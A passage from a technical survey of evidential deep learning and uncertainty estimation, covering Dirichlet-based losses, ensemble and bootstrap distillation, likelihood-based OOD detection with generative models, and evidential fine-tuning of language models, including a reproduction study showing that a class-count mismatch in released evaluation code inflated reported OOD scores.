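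They show that their own objective, too, is lowest when all the distributions collapse to points, and they recommend an entropy term and early stopping to prevent this. In simulations where the true position effects were known, their best version placed the distributions for those effects around the true values. It also predicted clicks better than a model without second-order distributions. These results support the locations of the distributions more than their widths, which they judged by eye because no standard test exists. The widths are also hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge because they depend on when training stops.

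Jürgens and colleagues also concede that OOD detection needs only relative uncertainty. An unfamiliar input must score higher than a familiar one, but the scores may have any scale. A user can therefore set a rejection threshold from held-out data, but cannot set it at a vacuity of 0.5 on the assumption that this value means the model is half ignorant.

### Vacuity as distributional uncertainty

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, a reply from May 2026, changes the interpretation instead. Much like Carlotti and colleagues, it describes the network as performing Bayesian updates with input-dependent counts, but it draws a more favourable conclusion. It accepts that vacuity does not vanish as the dataset grows and treats vacuity as a measure of distributional uncertainty.

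Under this interpretation, a constant value on the training data is less of a problem. Doubling the training set does not make a typical photograph of a dog any more or less typical, so a measure of unfamiliarity could reasonably stay the same. The constant would then serve as a baseline, and an input's unfamiliarity would be measured by how far its value exceeds it. But this defence depends entirely on the values the model assigns to unfamiliar inputs, which the Bayesian derivation does not determine.

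The paper's experiments offer some support. Vacuity, mutual information and the variance of the Dirichlet all rose as CIFAR-10 images were corrupted more severely, while disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. The agreement between the first three is weak evidence because their formulas make them all roughly proportional to 1/S. Their rise with corruption is more informative because the formulas don't guarantee it.

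The proposed method applies the KL penalty to all classes and replaces EDL's fixed schedule for λ with one that depends on the average S during training, though the designer must still choose a constant in the new schedule. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, vacuity detected house numbers with an AUPR of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the largest mean probability. On CIFAR-100 images, vacuity scored lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.88. The standard deviations of the vacuity results were 0.06 and 0.05, respectively, larger than either difference.

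### Evidential losses that approach ordinary ones

Hayta and colleagues defend the losses by comparing the expected loss under a Dirichlet with a simpler "plug-in" loss, which applies the same formula to the Dirichlet's mean. They prove that, for smooth losses such as squared error, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/(S + 1). The rate is similar for cross-entropy if the mean probability of the correct class stays above some positive minimum.

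The two versions of cross-entropy differ little even at modest levels of evidence. With ten classes and all the evidence on the correct one, the gap is 0.021 at 10 units of evidence and 0.0004 at 100. Ordinary softmax training is the special case in which the parameters are the exponentials of the logits and the loss is the plug-in cross-entropy.

Their experiment with spoken command words suggests that the simplification does little harm in practice. When entropy was the uncertainty score and 99.9% of the answers had to be correct, models trained with the expected loss correctly answered 82% of all recordings with EDL's KL penalty and 76% without it. Models trained with the plug-in loss and no penalty reached 84%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

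This helps anyone who wants to train such a classifier with standard tools, but it also supports the critics. If the expected loss barely differs from a function of the mean, the label-fitting part contains almost no information about the total concentration S once evidence is high, so something else has to determine S. The experiment only partly supports this argument. With S as the score and no penalty, the expected cross-entropy gave correct answers on only 47% of recordings, fewer than plain softmax, and adding the penalty raised this to 82%. But the plug-in loss reached 84% with the same score and no penalty, so the penalty is not the only way to make S useful for ranking errors on familiar words.

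### A test of epistemic calibration

In June 2026, Hoarau proposed a way to check second-order predictions against data. A two-class model is epistemically calibrated if, for every second-order distribution it outputs, the share of class 1 among the inputs given that distribution equals the distribution's mean.

Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the mean alone, which can hide errors. Suppose a model outputs (3, 1) for half of its inputs and (75, 25) for the other half, both with a mean of 0.75. If 65% of the first half and 85% of the second belong to class 1, the overall share is 75% and the model passes the ordinary test. It fails Hoarau's test because neither half has a class 1 share of 75%.

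An equivalent form of the condition also tests only the mean of the distribution, even though it refers to the variance. It requires the variance to equal the average squared distance between a probability drawn from the distribution and the true share. That average is always the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the true share, so the variance cancels and the condition only requires the gap to be zero. If exactly 75% of a group belongs to class 1, the distributions (3, 1), (75, 25) and (7,500, 2,500) all pass, because each has a mean of 75%.

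An evidential classifier with a constant S could therefore do well on this test whatever its target strength, except that the prior shifts its mean. With two classes and λ = 0.1, an input that always belongs to class 1 has an optimal mean of 11/12, which would count as an error on the test. Hoarau's main experiments cover ensembles, dropout and several Bayesian methods but no evidential network. The test can detect a misleading mean, but the objection that the spread is arbitrary remains.

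### What the theorems leave open

All of these optima minimise a loss averaged over the training distribution. An input that never occurs there has no weight in the average, so the loss is the same whatever the network outputs for it. This holds even with infinite data and a perfect optimiser.

A simple construction makes the gap plain. Take an ordinary softmax classifier with probabilities q_k and set

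α_k = 1 + 100 q_k

If q_k equals the true class probability on the training distribution, this network minimises the penalised loss with ten classes and λ = 0.01. Its total concentration is 110 for every input, so a digit, a shoe and random noise all have a vacuity of 0.09, and vacuity would have an AUROC of 0.5 as an OOD detector. The objective therefore permits a network that assigns as much evidence to OOD inputs as to training data.

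Trained evidential networks usually do better than that because they compute S from learned features, which unfamiliar images tend to activate less, as Pearce and colleagues found. Smaller activations often mean less evidence. A larger target strength forces the network to raise S further on familiar images, which may be why small values of λ improved detection. Softmax confidence also benefits from the weaker activation on unfamiliar images.

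Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential classifiers are best understood as energy-based OOD detectors, which other researchers introduced in 2020. The energy of an input is

−ln( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

and with α_k = exp(z_k) this is −ln S. Energy-based training adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss. One applies when a training image has an energy above a chosen threshold, and the other when an OOD image has an energy below a second threshold. Setting the thresholds to −ln ν and −ln K reproduces the aims of a Prior Network, with S near ν on training images and near K on OOD images. For ν = 100 and K = 10, the thresholds are −4.6 and −2.3. The Dirichlet makes the formulas convenient, but the detector needs only the overall level of the logits, which ordinary softmax training leaves free.

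The match is complete only for methods that train on OOD examples. The second penalty acts on those examples, but they determine S only for similar inputs. Belief matching trains without OOD examples and relies on its features to generalise. Density-based methods rely instead on a network structure that forces evidence down wherever the latent density is low. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on photographs, neither OOD training data nor a density model gave a clear advantage over belief matching. They traced this to practical weaknesses. The Prior Network was sensitive to the choice of architecture, and the density models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

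## Uncertainty over weights and latent variables

Shen and colleagues argue that the vacuity of evidential classifiers stays constant because these classifiers use a single trained network, with no distribution over the weights that could narrow as data accumulate. Some methods keep a distribution over the weights, and others add a probability model of the inputs.

### Disagreement between networks

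A deep ensemble is a set of networks that share no weights and are trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network is treated as a draw from the posterior, though random restarts sample it only approximately. Monte Carlo dropout trains a single network and keeps dropout on at test time, so each pass samples a different network from the same shared weights and predictions vary between passes. *Modeling Uncertainty by Learning a Hierarchy of Deep Neural Connections* (Rohekar, Novik and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier proof that dropout before every layer fits an approximate Bayesian posterior.

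In both cases, mutual information measures the disagreement, as in these examples with two networks and two classes:

| Probabilities of class 1 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The networks should disagree little near the training data because the loss penalises all of them for errors on the same images. More data rule out more of the functions the networks could represent. Away from the data, the loss does not constrain the predictions in this way, and they depend on chance factors such as the starting weights.

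Using mutual information to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs assumes, as Shen and colleagues state, that as the training set grows, the plausible networks come to agree on in-distribution inputs while still disagreeing on OOD ones. Training enforces only the agreement, and networks with the same architecture, loss and data may extrapolate in the same way. By Hein and colleagues' argument, each ReLU network becomes confident in some class far from the data, so mutual information is high there only if the networks choose different classes.

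### Fitting one Dirichlet to many networks

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to imitate an ensemble, so that the whole ensemble does not have to run on every input. In the standard version, the student learns only the ensemble's average prediction, not how much its members disagree. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, note that this loses the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

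Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, instead train the student to output a Dirichlet that fits all the members' predictions. For each training image, the loss is the average negative log density of those predictions:

−ln Γ(S) + the sum over k of ln Γ(α_k) − the sum over k of (α_k − 1) × (the average of ln p_k over the members)

For the predictions 0.6 and 0.4 in the table above, the best-fitting Dirichlet has parameters of about (12.5, 12.5), and for 0.9 and 0.1 they are about (0.65, 0.65). If the members agree exactly, the total concentration S grows without limit. The ensemble provides a sample of probability vectors, which labels do not, so S on training images depends on the members' disagreement rather than on a constant the designer chose.

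The fit is hard to optimise at first because the ensemble members' predictions on training images cluster in one corner of the simplex, while an untrained student puts its density near the centre. To bring the two distributions closer together, Malinin and colleagues divide the logits of both by a temperature, which they lower to 1 during training.

They first tested the method on points from three noisy spiral arms, with an ensemble of 100 networks. The student separated the two kinds of uncertainty near the data, but its epistemic uncertainty was low in some regions far from the data. Adding a ring of distant points to the training set, with the ensemble's predictions as targets, fixed this. Unlike Prior Network training, this does not require labeling which of the added points are OOD, because the ensemble provides the target for each.

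The next table gives their AUROCs on photographs, again with 100 networks. The single network and standard distillation use a measure of total uncertainty, and the others use mutual information. CIFAR-100 supplied the auxiliary images for CIFAR-10, and vice versa.

| Training data | OOD data | Single network | Ensemble | Standard distillation | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student with auxiliary images |
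|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.772 | 0.805 |

On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student kept about 60% of the ensemble's advantage over a single network without auxiliary images, and more than 85% with them. On CIFAR-10, it kept little of the advantage without auxiliary images. One reason is that ensemble members disagree less on images they trained on than on new ones, so the training set gives the student few examples of disagreement. Standard distillation did worse than a single network in all four tests, which suggests that the Dirichlet student's gains come from the information about disagreement.

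A Prior Network trained with the same auxiliary images outperformed all of these on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.958 on both test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it scored only 0.727 on TinyImageNet. Its performance depends on whether the auxiliary images represent the later OOD data, whereas the distilled network uses them only to learn how the ensemble behaves.

A Dirichlet distribution fits the ensemble's predictions well on familiar images but less well on OOD images, where the predictions may form several clusters or a crescent. The student then spreads its density too widely, so its uncertainty is higher than the ensemble's. This did not harm OOD detection, because it widened the gap in uncertainty between OOD and familiar images.

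*Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) addressed the difficulty that ensemble distribution distillation has with large numbers of classes. According to *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (2021), the solution first derives an intermediate Dirichlet from the ensemble, then fits the student to it with reverse KL. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) applies distribution distillation to regression, where each ensemble member predicts a Gaussian. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adapts the loss to about 100,000 networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior, without storing them all.

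### Distillation compared with other evidential methods

Shen and colleagues compared three sources of disagreement for a Dirichlet student. The first is an ensemble of 100 networks. The second, used by an earlier method called dropout distillation, is 100 dropout passes through one network. The third, used by their own method, bootstrap distillation, is 100 networks each trained on a different random 80% of the training images, so the disagreement also reflects the choice of data.

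The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score. The last column gives the average AUROC over SVHN, TinyImageNet, pictures of clothing and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | SVHN | TinyImageNet | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Belief matching | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| EDL | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
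| Posterior Network | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| I-EDL | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Distillation has little advantage here, since belief matching comes within a point of the best average and trains only one network. The two lowest results reflect the set-up as much as the methods. Using differential entropy raises the Natural Posterior Network's average from 0.20 to 0.63. Shen and colleagues also found that Prior Networks detect OOD images better without batch normalisation, which explains some of the conflicting published results for these networks.

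The differences are larger on CIFAR-100. Ensemble distillation had an average AUROC of 0.76. Belief matching and the Prior Network, the best of the other evidential methods, both averaged 0.71, and EDL averaged 0.67. With differential entropy, ensemble distillation reached 0.81 and the best of the other methods reached 0.70. Shen and colleagues report that bootstrap distillation is also among the best methods on this harder task. Dropout distillation, however, averaged 0.59 with mutual information and did worse than guessing on corrupted images, at 0.32. Distillation therefore helps only if the networks it imitates disagree more on out-of-distribution inputs than on in-distribution ones.

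The comparison leaves out softmax confidence and the original ensembles, so it can rank evidential methods but can't measure how much they improve on a plain classifier or how much performance is lost in distillation.

Distillation moves computation from prediction to training, since each student needs only a single forward pass at test time. Ensemble and bootstrap distillation each train 100 ordinary networks before the student, while dropout distillation trains one. Shen and colleagues varied the number of bootstrap networks from 5 to 100 and found that more networks improved detection, especially on CIFAR-100.

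Bootstrap distillation also corrects the failure that Shen and colleagues found in the standard objectives. The method's epistemic uncertainty on familiar images fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew. Shen and colleagues leave a proof for future work.

The student's distribution is probably too narrow to represent sampling uncertainty directly, because the subsets behind it overlap. Unlike bootstrap samples, they are drawn without replacement, and any two share about 80% of their images. For a simple average, the variance between such subsets is only a quarter of the variance between separate datasets of the full size. That ratio may not hold exactly for neural networks, which are more complicated and also vary with their random starts.

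### Keeping both levels

A model can also combine uncertainty over weights with a second-order output. For example, each network in an ensemble, or each network sampled from a Bayesian neural network, can output a Dirichlet distribution. The total entropy then splits into three parts: the expected entropy, the average mutual information within each network's Dirichlet, and the disagreement between the networks' mean predictions.

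Splitting epistemic uncertainty into disagreement between networks and the width of their individual Dirichlets distinguishes two networks that output (2, 1) and (1, 2) from two that both output (1, 1). Averaging the Dirichlets hides this difference. Both pairs have an expected entropy of 0.500 and a combined epistemic uncertainty of 0.193. Disagreement accounts for 0.057 of that uncertainty in the first pair and none in the second, and the rest is width.

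However, sampling the weights does not correct the width of each network's predicted distribution. If each network trains on a standard evidential loss, the regularisation weight λ still sets its total concentration, and only the disagreement between networks can shrink with more data. Adding this disagreement to the width would therefore give a total that only partly depends on the size of the training set.

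Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, use a Dirichlet differently. Their network is an ordinary softmax classifier, and the Dirichlet summarises 100 dropout passes. If the predicted class has mean probability m and variance v over those passes, inverting the formula for a Dirichlet's variance gives

S = m(1 − m)/v − 1

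and the uncertainty score is K/S. With ten classes and a mean of 0.9, a variance of 0.0001 gives S = 899 and a score of 0.01, while a variance of 0.01 gives S = 8 and a score of 1.25. As with exponential outputs, the score can exceed 1 because nothing keeps S above K.

For a network trained on MNIST, the median score was 0.33 on test digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. The clothing score corresponds to S = 0.52, which means that the variance across passes was about two thirds of the largest value the mean allows. Individual passes must often have been confident but contradicted each other. More worryingly, strong noise reduced accuracy on the digits to 10%, no better than guessing, but raised the score only to 0.53.

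Hoblos and colleagues also trained classifiers on passenger records from the Titanic and tested them on data about forest fires. Their method's median uncertainty score rose from 0.026 on the Titanic data to 2.0 on the forest fire data, while EDL's fell from 0.57 to 0.003, meaning EDL was more certain about the unfamiliar data. The datasets are small, and medians don't show how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

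### Priors that depend on the inputs

Bayesian neural networks usually start from a normal prior on each weight, which does little to specify how the network should behave on unfamiliar inputs. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) show a network with this prior that is overconfident outside its training data. They replace the weight prior with a prior on the network's predictions, which they impose through the training loss.

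For each training input x with value y, they create a perturbed input x̃ by adding Gaussian noise. The loss is

−ln p(y | x) + γ × KL( Normal(y, σ_y²) ‖ the prediction at x̃ )

The added term encourages a wide distribution at the perturbed input, centred on the original value so that the prediction still generalises. In the Bayesian version, the term applies to the distribution of the predicted mean, which comes from uncertainty about the last layer's weights. The network therefore learns weight uncertainty that affects its predictions just outside the training data.

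The method resembles a Prior Network with generated OOD examples, but its examples lie close to the training data. Hafner and colleagues hypothesise that high uncertainty at the boundary of the training data will spread to everything beyond it. In a one-dimensional problem with data in only two bands, the uncertainty extended smoothly outside them.

They then tested the method on flight delays, starting from ten labelled flights and letting the model choose which others to label. To choose well, the model needs high epistemic uncertainty where labels would help. The noise contrastive prior lowered the prediction error on later flights at every noise level they tried. It gave no advantage when the model was trained on all 700,000 training flights, where the root-mean-square error was 24.7 minutes, compared with 24.6 for the ordinary Bayesian network.

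None of these experiments tests OOD detection on images, where the hypothesis is harder to accept. Adding independent noise to each pixel makes a photograph grainy but doesn't bring it closer to a photograph of a different object. For images, Hafner and colleagues suggest correlated noise, such as blends of training images.

BRAINet, a model by Rohekar and colleagues, makes the prior depend on the structure of the training inputs. It starts by assuming that all input features depend on one another. It then runs statistical independence tests on random resamples of the data, removes the connections between features found to be independent, and splits the features into groups, repeating the process within each group. Different resamples can give different structures. Each structure determines the connections of a neural network, and BRAINet stores these networks as branches of one hierarchy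 whose deeper layers share weights.

To make a prediction, BRAINet repeatedly samples a sub-network, choosing between branches with probability proportional to exp(r), where r measures how well a branch's structure explains the training inputs. Rohekar and colleagues argue that an OOD input doesn't affect which structures are likely, so the prior over the classifier's weights should spread out for it. But the algorithm doesn't implement this directly, because the scores r come from the training data and are the same for every test input. Any extra uncertainty on an OOD input therefore has to come from disagreement between the sampled sub-networks, as in an ensemble.

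On MNIST, the number of distinct structures fell as the training set grew and levelled off above one. Smaller training sets therefore produce a broader prior, as they should.

For OOD detection, Rohekar and colleagues replaced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested it on house numbers:

| Score | Ordinary classifier | Monte Carlo dropout | BRAINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mean probability | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.921 |
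| Mutual information | – | 0.847 | 0.919 |
| Expected entropy | – | 0.906 | 0.930 |

BRAINet's disagreement was much more informative than dropout's, but expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, was a better score than either. Most of BRAINet's small gain over the ordinary classifier therefore seems to come from better average predictions.

### Why generative models prefer some unfamiliar images

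A generative model estimates the probability of inputs without using class labels. Using low probability to detect OOD images can fail, even though unfamiliar images should be less probable. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that normalising flows, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs (which predict an image pixel by pixel) trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

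*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is most common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation, which is that typical samples need not lie where the density is highest. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away. An input at the centre would have the highest possible likelihood and still be unlike any sample. The paper's test checks whether an input's likelihood is typical rather than whether it is high.

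Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, offer a different explanation based on levels of detail. A hierarchical variational autoencoder describes an image x with several layers of latent variables, z_1 to z_L:

p(x | z_1) × p(z_1 | z_2) × … × p(z_L)

The lowest layer, z_1, has many dimensions and mostly represents edges and textures, while the top layers have few dimensions and represent more of the content. The log-likelihood sums terms over all dimensions, so the lowest layers dominate it. The features these layers learn are useful for almost any image.

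Two experiments support this. Havtorn and colleagues trained one model on MNIST digits and another on pictures of clothing, then compared their internal features on the same images. The features were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones. The clothing model could also reconstruct digits surprisingly well, but when it generated the lower layers from the upper ones, without using the image, the digits looked more like clothes.

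### Comparing levels of the hierarchy

Their OOD score turns this observation into a number. The usual training objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which Havtorn and colleagues write as L. It infers all the latent variables from the image. A second bound, L^(>k), infers only the layers above k and samples the k lowest layers from the model's own predictions. The score is the difference

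LLR^(>k) = L − L^(>k)

The log-likelihood log p(x) appears in both bounds, so it cancels in their difference. The difference measures how much worse the description of an image becomes when the model has to predict the image's details from its high-level content. It is small for a familiar image, because the model can roughly predict the details this way, and larger for a digit given to a model trained on clothing.

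The averages below are in bits per pixel value, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. The model for photographs is BIVA, a larger hierarchy with ten layers.

| Training data | Test images | All layers inferred | Lowest layers predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (k = 1) | Clothing | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.056 |
| Clothing (k = 1) | Digits | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.284 |
| CIFAR-10 (k = 2) | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
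| CIFAR-10 (k = 2) | SVHN | 2.35 | 25.1 | 22.8 |

With all layers inferred, the unfamiliar images have the higher likelihood in both cases. The difference reverses this order, and it is five times as large for the digits as for the clothing.

For digits against clothing, the AUROC rose from 0.268 with the likelihood bound to 0.964 with the new score. Averaging over 250 samples to tighten the first bound raised the AUROC to 0.984. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, the new score reached an AUROC of 0.811 with a four-layer model and 0.891 with BIVA. Methods that use more information did better on that pair, with 0.984 for outlier exposure and 0.991 for a detector based on distances between the features of a classifier trained on labels.

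The reported figures use the k that gave the highest AUROC on each dataset, and choosing that k requires examples of the OOD data. For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any score is unusual for familiar data, but this would create more chances for false alarms.

They also expect the score to fail when only low-level details are unfamiliar, because it is designed to discount them. The score might therefore miss a camera fault that adds grain to otherwise ordinary photographs. A classifier would need this hierarchy as a separate model alongside it, because the hierarchy describes images and doesn't assign class probabilities.

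## Evidential fine-tuning of language models

A language model is already a classifier. At each step it computes one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers could in principle fine-tune it with any evidential loss, but they usually work with multiple-choice questions, which reduce tens of thousands of possible tokens to a few letters.

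### Answer letters as classes

The prompt contains a question, options labelled A to D, and an instruction to return the label of the correct one. The model runs once, and the method keeps only the next-token logits for the four letters. A softplus turns each logit into evidence, as in some versions of EDL:

α_k = 1 + ln(1 + exp(z_k))

Logits of 6, 0, 0 and 0 give parameters of about 7.0, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.7. The total concentration S is 12.1, the vacuity is 0.33 and the mean probability of A is 0.58, whereas a softmax would give A 0.99. Fine-tuning then minimises the EDL loss on labelled questions. To save memory, researchers commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small corrections to some of them.

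When a language model is fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, the classes are answer letters whose meanings change with every question. Option A may be a planet in one question and a mineral in the next, whereas the "dog" class in an image classifier always means dog. A question is usually called out-of-distribution if it comes from a different dataset than the fine-tuning questions, although the model may have read about the subjects of both datasets in pretraining.

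Free-form text doesn't fit this scheme. A Dirichlet needs a fixed set of mutually exclusive classes, but a sentence can often continue in several correct ways, and the training text contains only one of them. EDL's KL penalty would penalize evidence for the others as if they were wrong. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the flat prior would also outweigh the evidence, since 1,000 units of evidence for one token and none for the rest would give that token a probability of only 0.03.

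### An information bottleneck on the evidence

Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make a language model overconfident. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. After ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Llama2-7B answered 68% of the test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 30 percentage points. This suggests that its average confidence was about 98%.

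EDL helps, but it leaves evidence for the correct class unrestrained. Li and colleagues' method, IB-EDL, restrains it by making the logits noisy. The model outputs a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k for each option. Training draws 20 values of each logit from the corresponding Gaussian, converts them to Dirichlet parameters, and averages EDL's expected squared error over the draws. It then adds the penalty

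β × ½ × the sum over k of (μ_k² + σ_k² − 2 ln σ_k − 1)

This is β times the KL divergence of each logit's distribution from a standard Gaussian. The μ_k² term limits the evidence. A mean of 2 gives about 2.1 units of evidence and adds 2 to the sum after halving, while a mean of 10 gives 10 units and adds 50. The penalty also applies to the correct option.

The derivation starts from the information bottleneck principle, which seeks an intermediate representation Z that keeps information about the label Y and discards other information about the input X:

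maximise I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X)

Here I is mutual information. Both terms are hard to compute, so Li and colleagues replace the first with a lower bound and the second with an upper bound, the average KL divergence. They apply the bottleneck to the logits rather than to an internal layer because a known formula converts logits to label probabilities. With an internal layer, the rest of the network would only approximate that step, and the lower bound might not hold. However, the bound applies to a log loss, which they replace with the squared error for stability, so the final objective is partly heuristic. As with λ in other evidential losses, the choice of β influences how much evidence the model assigns to training questions.

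The next table gives the calibration error in percentage points for Llama3-8B, fine-tuned separately on each dataset. Laplace-LoRA approximates a Bayesian posterior over the LoRA weights.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.7 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Ensemble | 18.2 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
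| Laplace-LoRA | 18.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| EDL | 6.5 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| R-EDL | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| IB-EDL | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

IB-EDL has the lowest calibration error on four of the six datasets, is about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning, and adds less than 2% to the model's computation. EDL's calibration error on SciQ comes partly from underconfidence. It answered 93% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can explain at most 7 of its 11 points of error. The comparison omits temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence that takes the least computation, so it doesn't establish that calibration needs an evidential loss.

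To test OOD detection, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and used ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA as OOD data. With Llama3-8B, softmax confidence after ordinary fine-tuning had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.64. IB-EDL reached 0.88 to 0.89 with the largest mean probability as the score, and 0.85 to 0.95 with vacuity. Most of this apparent advantage depended on the number of classes in the evaluation code.

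### How the number of options changes vacuity

Vacuity is K / S, where K is the number of classes. Suppose three familiar and three unfamiliar questions all have four options, and the two groups have the same three values of S. The AUROC for vacuity should then be 0.50. The table shows the result if the evaluation code scores the unfamiliar questions as though they had five options.

| S with four options | Vacuity, K = 4 | K = 5, same S | K = 5, fifth option with no evidence |
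|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If S stays the same, every unfamiliar score rises by 25%, and the AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.72. If the fifth option adds 1 to S, as the standard form requires, the AUROC is 0.67. The model's evidence for the original options is the same in every case. The effect is larger when scores are close together. If all the vacuities were within 25% of one another, multiplying one group by 1.25 would produce an AUROC of 1.

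McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, proves that adding the same number of zero-evidence options to both groups does no harm. If m options are added, a vacuity of u becomes

u(K + m) / (K + m × u)

which increases with u, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. Only a mismatch between the groups causes the problem.

McNamara found the class-count mismatch while trying to reproduce IB-EDL's OOD results. The released code used four classes for OpenBookQA but five for both ARC datasets, although 99.5% of ARC questions have four options. The five-class setting seems to originate in the code for Laplace-LoRA, and it also appears in the later method C-LoRA. CommonsenseQA questions do have five options, which creates a separate mismatch.

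McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA with the released code and with an independent implementation, then scored the OOD questions with five classes and with four. The table gives the AUROC for vacuity before and after this correction. The mathematics questions, from the MMLU benchmark, have four options, and McNamara deliberately introduced the mismatch for them.

| OOD questions | EDL, released code | IB-EDL, released code | EDL, new code | IB-EDL, new code |
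|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 → 0.601 | 0.967 → 0.670 | 0.859 → 0.581 | 0.976 → 0.631 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 → 0.546 | 0.961 → 0.596 | 0.840 → 0.494 | 0.972 → 0.545 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 → 0.650 | 0.941 → 0.597 | 0.845 → 0.593 | 0.962 → 0.687 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.951 → 0.918 | 0.979 → 0.865 | 0.952 → 0.898 | 0.939 → 0.723 |

The largest drops are 0.346 for EDL and 0.427 for IB-EDL, both on ARC-Easy with the new code, where AUPR falls by 0.634 and 0.745 respectively. The mismatch also hides differences between the test sets. With the new code and five classes, IB-EDL seems to detect ARC-Easy slightly better than mathematics, but with four classes it is close to chance on ARC-Easy and clearly better on mathematics.

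The new code's mismatched ARC and mathematics scores change only K and keep S fixed, so the largest mean probability does not change. In the released code, the fifth class contains the model's evidence for the letter E, so the mismatch also inflates the AUROC of the largest mean probability. Correcting the mismatch reduces this AUROC from 0.933 to 0.595 for IB-EDL on ARC-Easy.

The mismatch may have favoured evidential methods over ordinary fine-tuning. McNamara considers the relative comparisons between methods unaffected because they all used the same setting, but the same setting can affect methods differently. If an option E with a logit of −4 is added to the earlier logits of 6, 0, 0 and 0, the softmax probability of A stays at 0.99, while its mean under the Dirichlet falls from 0.58 to 0.53, because even an option with no evidence adds 1 to S. IB-EDL's corrected AUROC of 0.60 on ARC-Easy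 is close to the 0.58 that Li and colleagues reported for ordinary fine-tuning, although McNamara did not re-score that baseline.

A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed even larger shifts. On ARC-Easy, correcting the class count reduced the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.376 for EDL and from 0.985 to 0.406 for IB-EDL. Values below 0.5 mean that the model usually produced more evidence on the supposedly unfamiliar questions, possibly because they are easier. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each dataset, it answered ARC-Easy more accurately than OpenBookQA.

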